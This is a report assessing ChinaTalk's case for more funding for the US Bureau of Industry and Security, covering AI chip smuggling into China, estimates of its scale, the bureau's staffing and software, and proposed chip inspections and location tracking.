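# ChinaTalk's case for funding the Bureau of Industry and Security

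## The bureau, the chip rules and what ChinaTalk has asked for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive goods and enforces the rules on them. It mainly handles "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. Since October 2022 those items have included the most powerful AI chips, and the bureau has had the job of keeping them out of China. ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast, has argued that the bureau has too little money, staff and technical capacity for that job, and that Congress should pay for more.

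### The path of a single chip

The bureau has two main parts. Export Administration processes licence applications, advises exporters and drafts changes to the regulations, while Export Enforcement monitors compliance and pursues violations, according to *U.S. Export Controls*, a Commerce Department guide for companies that sell to China. A complaint about the bureau's resources can concern either part, and the remedies differ, because faster licensing would not help the bureau find chips exported without a licence application.

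Suppose a company in Shanghai orders servers containing the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, from an American manufacturer. The manufacturer first classifies the product by looking it up on the Commerce Control List, where powerful AI chips fall under entry 3A090. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research institute RAND, described that category in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* of January 2025 as basically Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, and anything above it. The manufacturer also checks the buyer against the government's lists of restricted parties. The most important is the Entity List, which names organisations that officials have reason to think threaten US national security or foreign policy.

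A seller needs a licence to export a controlled chip to China. The bureau reviews applications with other agencies, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For some orders above $50,000, the applicant must also get a statement about the end user from China's Ministry of Commerce. Before deciding, bureau officials can visit the buyer to check whether the company is what it claims to be.

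If the bureau grants the licence, the exporter files an electronic record of the shipment, including the classification number, and ships the goods. After that, the bureau's main tool is the end-use check, a visit to confirm that the item is where the buyer said it would be and that the buyer is using it as declared. Export control officers based at embassies and consulates in seven locations carry out these checks abroad. They can also check goods that didn't need a licence. If a company prevents a visit, or officials cannot confirm its reliability, it may face closer scrutiny on later applications or be added to the Entity List. Exporters generally need a licence to send a listed company anything that the US export regulations cover.

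The last stage is investigation and penalty. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes two large recent cases. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, admitted 61 violations over sales to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. Including a parallel criminal case, this cost the company $140 million. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for shipping equipment from South Korea without a licence. That was twice the value of the transactions, the statutory maximum. Both are established companies with records to examine and money to pay penalties. A shell company that buys chips for resale into China may have neither, and it will not have applied for a licence.

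The rules have changed almost every year. In October 2022 the bureau restricted exports to China of chips above set performance thresholds, along with equipment for making advanced chips. In October 2023 it closed gaps in the chip rules and extended them to Chinese companies operating anywhere in the world, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, a costly component of AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, sorted all countries into three tiers and required a licence for AI chips worldwide, with exemptions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule and stopped enforcing it, but a year later had still not removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations. In September 2025 the bureau extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended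 the change until November 2026 during trade talks with China. In January 2026 it moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In May 2026 it made news by reminding exporters that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence for controlled chips.

### The July 2023 article

Schneider earned a master's degree in economics at Peking University and worked at the Eurasia Group, Bridgewater and Kwai before hosting ChinaTalk. He has been an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Much of ChinaTalk's coverage of export controls consists of interview transcripts, so it matters which speaker made a claim.

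Days after the October 2022 rules appeared, Schneider (2022) asked in *EMERGENCY PODCAST* whether they were "really enforceable". The guest was Kevin Wolf, a lawyer and former bureau official. In May 2023 Wolf told a House subcommittee that the bureau needed "at least a doubling of their current budget", and perhaps a quadrupling of its resources, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). Several lawmakers agreed, so the argument for more money already had support in Congress when ChinaTalk took it up.

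ChinaTalk's own version came on 11 July 2023 in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023), which first ran in *Foreign Policy*. Tim Fist worked at CNAS and Lennart Heim at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Schneider, Fist and Heim made four requests.

Their most developed proposal was a programme of chip inspections. They argued that enforcement relied too heavily on licensing, which shell companies could get around. They cited officials who had told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, that Russian and Chinese military buyers could set up such a company in "mere days", while uncovering the smuggling could take years. Sellers would register each controlled chip with the bureau, and officials would visit a random sample of registered owners to check that they still had the chips. The inspections were meant mainly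 to catch smuggling on the scale of a supercomputer, which takes thousands of chips, rather than a few boxes in a suitcase.

They also asked for Know Your Customer rules, which would require cloud companies to verify who their customers are. A Chinese firm that could not buy a controlled chip could still rent one over the internet, and in 2023 this was legal even for firms on the US blacklist. iFlytek, a Chinese AI company blacklisted over human rights abuses, was doing it. Schneider and colleagues nevertheless opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They reasoned that those customers would move to providers outside the United States, where Washington had no workable way to restrict them, whereas chips in American data centres remain subject to American law. They proposed checks like those banks use against money laundering, strictest for customers who want thousands of chips at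 once. Companies would do most of this work, so the proposal depends more on a new rule than on new funding.

Near the end, they asked Congress to "grant the BIS a larger budget" and better tools. They wrote that the bureau's budget had not grown in proportion to the number of items it controls. Its software was outdated and its offices were understaffed, with only two enforcement officials based in China, and its analysts, they said, could not match US trade data to the categories of controlled goods. They gave no total, but they put the inspections at under $5 million a year and cited a larger sum that CSIS had recommended for modernising the bureau's technology. In the paper that made that recommendation, *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, CSIS complained that nearly all the debate was about when to impose controls rather than how to enforce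 them.

ChinaTalk's last request was for closer work with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, India and South Korea to share information and coordinate enforcement.

### What Schneider and his guests said later

The budget argument did not become a regular theme. Three months later, Schneider reviewed the first year of the October 2022 rules in *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*. He complained that the rules had loopholes and that the Biden administration had grown cautious to keep relations with Beijing stable, but he did not mention the bureau's budget.

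In July 2024 ChinaTalk guest Nazak Nikakhtar, who was acting head of the bureau during the first Trump administration, came close to rejecting the argument when she said that increasing appropriations "is not the solution, as money is limited". She was talking about the government's whole effort against China, so the remark is weaker evidence about the bureau's own budget. Her diagnosis, which did cover the bureau, was that presidents had set vague goals and left agencies to interpret them, career officials had spent two decades believing that their purpose was to promote exports, and industry lobbied hard. Schneider doubted that any president could impose clear goals on a quarrelling cabinet, but did not address her point about money. He did bring up licensing data, which showed about $335 billion in approved applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List between 2018 and 2023,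 according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Biden, Trump Officials Say More Actions Expected to Constrain China Tech Advances*. Those approvals reflect licensing policy, which a larger enforcement staff would not change.

Schneider gives his own views most clearly in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider 2024), a December 2024 conversation about that month's new rules. He gave the package a C+ at best and argued that good export controls were fairly simple. Congress had already granted the legal powers, he said, so officials should write clear rules and "enforce them with billion-dollar fines". Greg Allen of CSIS said the problem was that the bureau used only a law-enforcement approach, which presumes innocence until there is proof, so it treated Huawei's chip plants as makers of older chips until someone showed otherwise. He contrasted this with counterintelligence,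 where a service withdraws a security clearance on suspicion because the damage is done by the time proof arrives.

Schneider's reply was the closest he came in that conversation to the 2023 argument. It had taken a teardown by a private firm, TechInsights, to discover that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had been making chips for Huawei, and he took this as a sign of how limited the government's investigative capacity was. Allen disagreed, at least about the intelligence agencies, which he said had the ability but lacked the will. In the second half of the conversation, Schneider asked the guests what they would tell the incoming Commerce Secretary, and nobody mentioned the bureau's budget. Schneider raised the idea of replacing 200-page rulebooks with five-page directives. Billion-dollar fines require investigators who can build a case, so his position is compatible with the 2023 article,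 but he did not make the connection.

Guests spoke more readily about the bureau's resources. In the January 2025 episode on the AI Diffusion Rule, Goodrich called the bureau "quite limited in its enforcement capability", and Heim, by then at RAND, said of the rule's designers that "they don't have enough money". That April, in ChinaTalk's *Trump's Semis Trade Policy*, the semiconductor analyst Jay Goldberg asked how a short-staffed bureau could enforce even the existing rules while Chinese companies kept setting up new shells. ChinaTalk made the point in its own words in Schneider's notes to that episode, which listed a bureau "badly under-resourced to enforce the rules" among the possible effects of blanket tariffs. Schneider also interviewed the journalist behind the hardware channel Gamers Nexus about the black market in chips, and the notes to that episode listed "weaknesses in enforcement"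 as a topic.

By June 2026 the discussion had turned to competence. In *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) spoke with Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, about a reminder that the bureau had sent exporters on a Sunday two weeks before. According to McGuire, the Biden administration deleted the clause covering Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, because the new worldwide licence requirement made the clause redundant. The Trump administration then stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement without restoring the clause, he said, and some companies read the text literally and concluded that they could sell the most advanced chips without a licence to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example. McGuire did not know how many chips had shipped this way. He called for "competent enforcement" and for regulations that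 match the administration's actual policy. Schneider called the loophole "serious bureaucratic malpractice". Neither asked for more money for the bureau. The only budget Schneider mocked as too small was that of CAISI, a separate government body that evaluates AI models.

ChinaTalk's explicit call for appropriations thus rests mainly on a July 2023 article, written with two co-authors. The later remarks it published were scattered and mostly came from guests. Other organisations did lobby for the money. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged House and Senate appropriators to fully fund the bureau's 2025 budget request, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued for full funding in written testimony to a House appropriations subcommittee.

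That request is still specific enough to test. It comes down to four claims:

1. Smuggling is large: enough controlled chips reach China illegally to support serious military or AI work.
2. The bureau lacks the means to stop it, because it is short of staff, modern software and officers abroad.
3. Affordable measures would work, above all random inspections.
4. Congress should pay for them.

Someone can accept the account of smuggling and still reject the case for more funding. Nikakhtar and Allen both thought the controls were failing, but they blamed a lack of direction and will, which Congress cannot supply by appropriating more money.

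## How controlled chips reach China, and how many

ChinaTalk's case for a larger budget starts from the claim that large numbers of controlled chips are smuggled into China. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the evidence comes from prosecutions, reporting on the black market, and estimates that draw on both.

Smugglers move controlled chips into China in two stages. In the first, diversion, a buyer outside China orders the chips, hides who will use them and sends them on. In the second, resale, a dealer inside China sells them to the company or laboratory that wants them. Diversion breaks US law, but resale breaks no Chinese law, so dealers can advertise openly. American officials have to stop the chips before they enter China.

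Many of the known routes run through Southeast Asia. In a Los Angeles case, exporters labelled shipments for Malaysia or Singapore. Neither destination required a licence at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The Commerce Department announced only on 16 November 2026 that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

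### The trade Steve Burke found

Schneider's August 2025 interview with Gamers Nexus journalist Steve Burke is ChinaTalk's most detailed account of the trade. Burke had travelled around Asia for a documentary, which he later adapted as *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). He told ChinaTalk that he started by searching Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace, for banned products and found them everywhere.

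In the United States, Burke met a man who bought cards from private sellers on Craigslist and Facebook Marketplace and got them to China for a profit. Small traders in China bought from people like him. One trader, Vincent, ran his company alone and had to ask Burke whether the RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, was banned. Burke also visited a repair shop that replaced failed parts costing a few cents and added memory to make cards more useful for AI. The owner wasn't trying to evade anything, but such shops keep controlled chips working in China long after they would otherwise have broken down.

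Most of these people handled small numbers, and often gaming cards, so their stories are weak evidence of how many chips reach China. The exception was a firm in Taiwan that tests server equipment for other companies. Burke saw Grace Blackwell systems there, which are among Nvidia's most powerful, and an employee told him they would go to a client in China after testing. The firm did not let him film them, so his word is the only evidence for this part of the account.

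### What prosecutors have proved

The best-established of the large cases is Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to MLex (2025). They allegedly falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them, and received more than $50 million in transfers from China, according to the US Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network*. The department also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, but Hsu's plea does not establish their guilt.

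The $160 million includes attempted exports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts only 1,776 of these chips as having reached China, based on the plea deal.

The Supermicro case is much larger and less settled. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China: Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor described in the indictment as a "fixer". Prosecutors allege that the three arranged sales to a front company with far too little capacity to store or use the servers, that brokers sent most of the servers on to China, and that the group showed inspectors dummy servers.

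Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. EconoTimes reported that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and that Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Sun's plea makes the conspiracy hard to dispute but does not establish how many servers reached China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth there, all from April and May 2025, though Epoch AI reads other passages as meaning that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth arrived.

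Prosecutors have continued to bring charges. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. In October, US agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

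The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is the weakest of the three big cases. Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. The suspicion rests largely on the difference of about 50,000 chips.

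The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, US and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, after which the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but they are still investigating the company and six other people. In November 2026, the bureau added Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion in the filing quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The bureau can list a company on that basis without proving that anyone smuggled a chip.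 Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has announced an audit of its inventory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling, according to the researcher Erich Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). One of his arguments was that nobody could fit a Grace Blackwell system in a pocket, to which Burke responded in the ChinaTalk interview that it fits in a crate. In October 2026, after B300 chips were found in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, Nvidia instead called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

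On 3 December 2026 Huang dropped his denial, telling the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said that customers often leave servers boxed for weeks or months, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed once it "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Unopened boxes could account for some of the missing 50,000 chips, but Megaspeed's reluctance to open them leaves that uncertain.

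### ChinaTalk's estimate

Since December 2026, the dispute has been about how many chips have been smuggled into China. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimates the total by the end of 2025 at about 452,000 H100-equivalents. He converted each chip into this unit by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, so Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5.

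For 2024, Zakaria used a CNAS estimate by Grunewald and Fist (a co-author of ChinaTalk's 2023 article). They multiplied a likely number of dealers by a likely number of chips per dealer and got a median of 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of about 17,500 to 780,000. Zakaria reasoned that smugglers would take only the best chips and counted each as one H100-equivalent. This somewhat overstates the total, because CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s, each equivalent to roughly a third of an H100. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents.

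Zakaria estimated the 2025 total with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the total and repeats the process, here 200,000 times. The inputs reflected the B200's arrival, a Financial Times report that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips in a single quarter, and the April 2025 US restriction on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. That restriction gave Chinese buyers more reason to use the black market. The median result was 312,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000.

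Adding 140,000 and 312,000 gives 452,000. Zakaria also added the ends of the two ranges, which gives about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Unless the errors for the two years are closely linked, both are unlikely to fall at the same extreme, so a proper 90% range would be narrower.

The estimate also depends heavily on what prosecutors reveal. Before the Supermicro charges, the simulation's median for 2025 was 240,000. Zakaria then raised the lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose by 30%. According to the article, "every new data point can wildly alter the estimate".

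### Epoch AI's estimate and the detection rate

Epoch AI, also in April 2026, estimated the number of smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers separately estimated how many chips were diverted and how many were resold. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

To estimate diversion, the researchers listed the alleged cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that. The researchers then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, counting anywhere from zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. Finally, they scaled the result up to cover smuggling that journalists and officials had missed.

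The diversion estimate of 530,000 depends largely on the assumed detection rate. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China, and those cases are 80% of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000. At a detection rate of 25% it is 600,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI used a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10 to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. It drew on tax evasion, where detection is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%. It argued that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. This reasoning by analogy is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

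To estimate resale, the researchers followed CNAS's method of multiplying the number of dealers by the sales per dealer. They assumed that 38 to 150 dealers each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year in 2024, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave a median of 700,000 chips. They combined the resale and diversion estimates by averaging simulated results, with more weight on diversion.

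| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Most of the difference comes from 2025, for which Epoch AI assumed that about half of the smuggled chips were B200s or the newer B300s. The overlap between the estimates would be stronger confirmation if they were independent, but both rely on the CNAS method, the Supermicro indictment and the same few newspaper investigations, and Zakaria, Grunewald and Fist all gave Epoch AI feedback on its draft.

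Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap this large is consistent with billions of dollars of smuggling.

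C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions and found far less. It identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in about six months as part of larger contracts. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in documents, so its totals are a minimum. Its more useful finding is that most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

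### What this implies about enforcement

The evidence supports ChinaTalk's claim that smuggling is large. Even Epoch AI's low figure of 290,000 chips is many times the few thousand in the smuggled supercomputer that the 2023 article warned about. Nvidia's phrase "drop in the bucket" is defensible only as a share of world supply, since Epoch AI's median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. It is less clear how much of the smuggled hardware works in large clusters because, as ChinaTalk pointed out, Nvidia would not service it. Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that almost half of China's AI computing power comes from smuggled chips combined with chips that Chinese firms access remotely, which is generally lawful.

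None of these estimates shows that a shortage of money caused the leakage. Smuggling grew between 2024 and 2025 partly because the H20 restriction increased demand, according to Epoch AI. The Los Angeles shipments exploited a gap in the licensing rules, which officials could have closed without new funds. The bureau put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after the end-use check. More investigators or a decision by senior officials might have shortened that delay, and the criminal investigation may have held the listing back.

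The detection rate also affects what more funding could achieve. If investigators and reporters already know about 80% of smuggling, extra inspectors would find little new, and the bureau would gain more from acting faster on the cases it has. If they know about only 10%, extra inspectors would have much more to find.

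## What the bureau lacks, and the inspections ChinaTalk proposed

In its 2023 article, ChinaTalk complained that the bureau had too few people, too little presence abroad and outdated software. The best public check on those complaints is GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit of the bureau's resources between 2013 and 2024.

### Staff at home and abroad

The bureau's funding roughly doubled over that period, a rise of 52% after inflation, and its funded positions grew from 403 to 585. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects American communications and data networks from foreign adversaries, which is separate from export controls. Export Administration gained one position, from 217 to 218, while the number of licence applications it processed each year rose by 53%. Export Enforcement grew by 44%, from 171 positions to 247, nearly as much as the number of end-use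 checks, which rose from 1,033 in 2013 to 1,509 in 2023.

Enforcement staffing therefore kept up with the number of checks officials completed, but not necessarily with the number needed. During the same decade the United States introduced the chip rules and sweeping controls on exports to Russia.

The bureau could not show GAO how many people it needed. It last made a long-term plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after 2017. In March 2024 it produced an assessment that called for more enforcement and technical experts, but it did not give GAO the model behind the numbers. Officials said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead, and that legal limits on federal spending often made them cut their requests. The requests may therefore understate the need, but nobody has published a well-founded estimate of the shortage. The bureau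 also had 52 vacancies at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 19 of them in enforcement, so it could have filled some positions that Congress had already funded.

GAO's staffing figures stop there. The administration has since asked for more agents and engineers, while career staff have left.

The article counts only two enforcement officials in China, but that may matter less than it seems. An officer in China can visit a licensed buyer, but a smuggled chip has no declared Chinese owner to visit. When chips travel through Malaysia or Singapore, the bureau needs an officer near the declared buyer before the chips move on. Its officers work from only seven locations and have to cover every kind of controlled item, not just chips.

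### Software and technical knowledge

The complaint about software came largely from CSIS, which interviewed more than 50 people, including current and former bureau officials, for its 2022 paper. They described a trade database so unreliable that running the same search twice might return different records. Analysts worked mainly with Google and old versions of Excel. One interviewee estimated that enforcement officers spent 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it.

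CSIS recommended an extra $44.6 million a year, the sum that the ChinaTalk article cited:

- $25 million a year for five years for new technology and the staff to use it
- $18.4 million for 48 enforcement positions
- $1.2 million for offices where those people could handle classified material

The new software would connect company registries, shipping data and government records. An analyst could then see, for example, that a supposed tractor manufacturer had the same phone number as a supplier to the Russian military. CSIS included the enforcement positions because analysts were already identifying more suspicious companies than the existing staff could inspect, and better analysis would identify even more. It forecast that modest investment could make analysts five to ten times more productive.

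Some of the problems remained when GAO reported in 2025. The bureau kept information about licence applications in several classified and unclassified systems, and Energy Department officials who reviewed applications did not always know that a background report on a foreign buyer existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended denying an application just to start a formal dispute, which gave them access to more of the file. The bureau had asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget request to begin a broader modernisation, far less than CSIS recommended.

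More money would not fix everything the auditors found. Defense Department officials identified seven licences from which the bureau had removed agreed conditions without consulting them. The bureau said it had removed conditions from five, because those conditions were redundant or did not apply. It could have consulted the other agencies without a larger budget.

Technical knowledge is harder to measure than staffing. To decide whether a chip needs a licence, the bureau relies mainly on a score that multiplies the chip's peak number of operations per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Burke complained to ChinaTalk that the formula measures performance badly. It has a well-known weakness: it ignores how quickly a chip can move data to and from memory, which often limits how fast the chip can run an AI model. This let Nvidia design the H20 with a low score but fast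 memory. A better formula would take a few engineers who understand the hardware, rather than a large workforce, and senior officials willing to change the rule.

### The chip register and random checks

CSIS observed that expensive, durable goods are easier to track than cheap ones sold in bulk, especially when few companies make them. Schneider and colleagues thought this applied to AI chips. They wrote that probably fewer than a dozen companies sold chips powerful enough to fall under the controls in 2023, and that five of the largest made only six such models between them.

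The register ChinaTalk proposed would identify each chip by a unique number from the factory. Sellers would have to report any resale and any chip that was lost or destroyed. If a smuggler resold a chip without reporting it, the register would still list the smuggler as the owner, and the smuggler would be unable to produce the chip in a random check.

The bureau would not need to check most of the chips, because a smuggled supercomputer would leave thousands of them missing. Suppose that a share f of all registered chips is missing. A single random check finds its chip in place with probability 1 − f. If the register is much larger than the sample, n checks all find their chips in place with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of discovering at least one missing chip is therefore:

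1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 5,000 checks, the chance of finding at least one missing chip reaches 90% when f, the share of chips missing, is about 0.046%. In an illustrative register of 2 million chips, that is about 920 chips, fewer than it takes to build a supercomputer. The article's estimate that 5,000 checks a year would give more than 90% confidence is therefore sound for a register of this size. With 10 million chips, the threshold would rise to about 4,600, and the bureau would need more checks to detect a smaller theft with the same confidence.

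The formula also assumes that inspectors always notice when a chip is missing. If they detect only one deception in three, each check finds a missing chip with probability f/3, and the threshold triples. The table shows how many of the 2 million chips would have to be missing for the bureau to have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

| Checks a year | Inspectors always notice | Inspectors notice one time in three |
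|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45,500 | 137,000 |
| 1,509 (all end-use checks in 2023) | 3,050 | 9,150 |
| 5,000 | 920 | 2,760 |

The 90% is the chance that inspections expose a theft of a given size if it has happened, so a year in which inspectors find every chip they check does not mean there is a 90% chance that nobody is smuggling.

Actual smuggling appears to far exceed these thresholds. If 3% of registered chips were missing, in line with Epoch AI's median estimate, 100 reliable checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The bureau would therefore not need 5,000 checks to learn that smuggling was happening.

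A larger sample would better show where the chips had gone missing. Suppose one company owned 136,000 of the 2 million chips, as many as Megaspeed imported, and could not show inspectors 50,000 of them. About 340 of the 5,000 checks would be on that company's chips, and about 125 of those would fail, giving investigators a good reason to start there.

The work before and after the inspections would be harder than the inspections themselves. The bureau would have to build the register and keep it accurate as chips passed from manufacturers to server makers, distributors and cloud companies. Chips sold before the register existed would be missing from it unless their owners came forward. A failed check would show that a chip was not where it should be, but not who had taken it or where. Officials would then have to trace the chip and act on what they learned, which can be slow, as the Megaspeed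 case showed.

### Whether $5 million would be enough

A budget of $5 million for 5,000 inspections allows at most $1,000 for each, before the cost of the register. The scheme would more than quadruple the bureau's 2023 total of end-use checks. The costs are hard to compare because, as GAO pointed out, the bureau's workload figures do not cover the time or staff that each activity takes.

As a rough comparison, CSIS's proposal budgeted $18.4 million for 48 enforcement positions, or about $383,000 each. At that rate, $5 million would pay for 13 people. Each would have to make more than 380 checks a year, which they could not do if every chip required a separate trip.

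But AI chips are often concentrated in large data centres, so an inspector could check many of them in one visit. If the average visit covered 20 chips, the bureau would need only 250 visits and could spend $20,000 on each. The $5 million estimate is plausible if most chips are in large data centres, and too low if they are scattered among small buyers. Even at five times the price, the inspections would cost less than the full CSIS package. Schneider and colleagues also suggested using manufacturers' existing chip maintenance networks, which would save money but give part of the job to companies with a commercial interest in the result.

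Deception is a more serious problem than cost. Greg Allen of CSIS told a House panel in 2025 that companies had deceived inspectors, and the Supermicro indictment describes dummy servers used for that purpose. An inspector who counts boxes or reads labels can miss a fake. Reading the number electronically from a working chip would be a much better test, but the inspector would need equipment and training. Owners should also get little warning, so that they don't have time to borrow chips for the day.

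### Checking location remotely

A chip can also help to verify its own location. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long it takes to receive a reply that only that chip can produce. Because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from a chip less than 200 kilometres away. Someone can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually be enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, though not to identify a building.

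Remote checks can cover far more chips than inspectors can visit, and can be repeated every day. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports remote checks, argues that the bureau could then concentrate its limited resources on smuggling. But a chip cannot reply if it is switched off, still in its box, or disconnected from the internet by a smuggler. A missing reply would therefore not prove smuggling, and someone would still have to visit. Remote checks would work better for choosing which sites to inspect than for replacing inspections.

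Nvidia has begun to do some of this itself. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It gave no start date. The software uses data from servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), which is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported.

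Earlier, in March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking mandates in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports that law, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, but its November announcement makes his account more believable.

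### How far the Chip Security Act has got

The proposed law is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The original Senate version would have given exporters 180 days to add location verification to controlled chips and required them to report diversion or tampering, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

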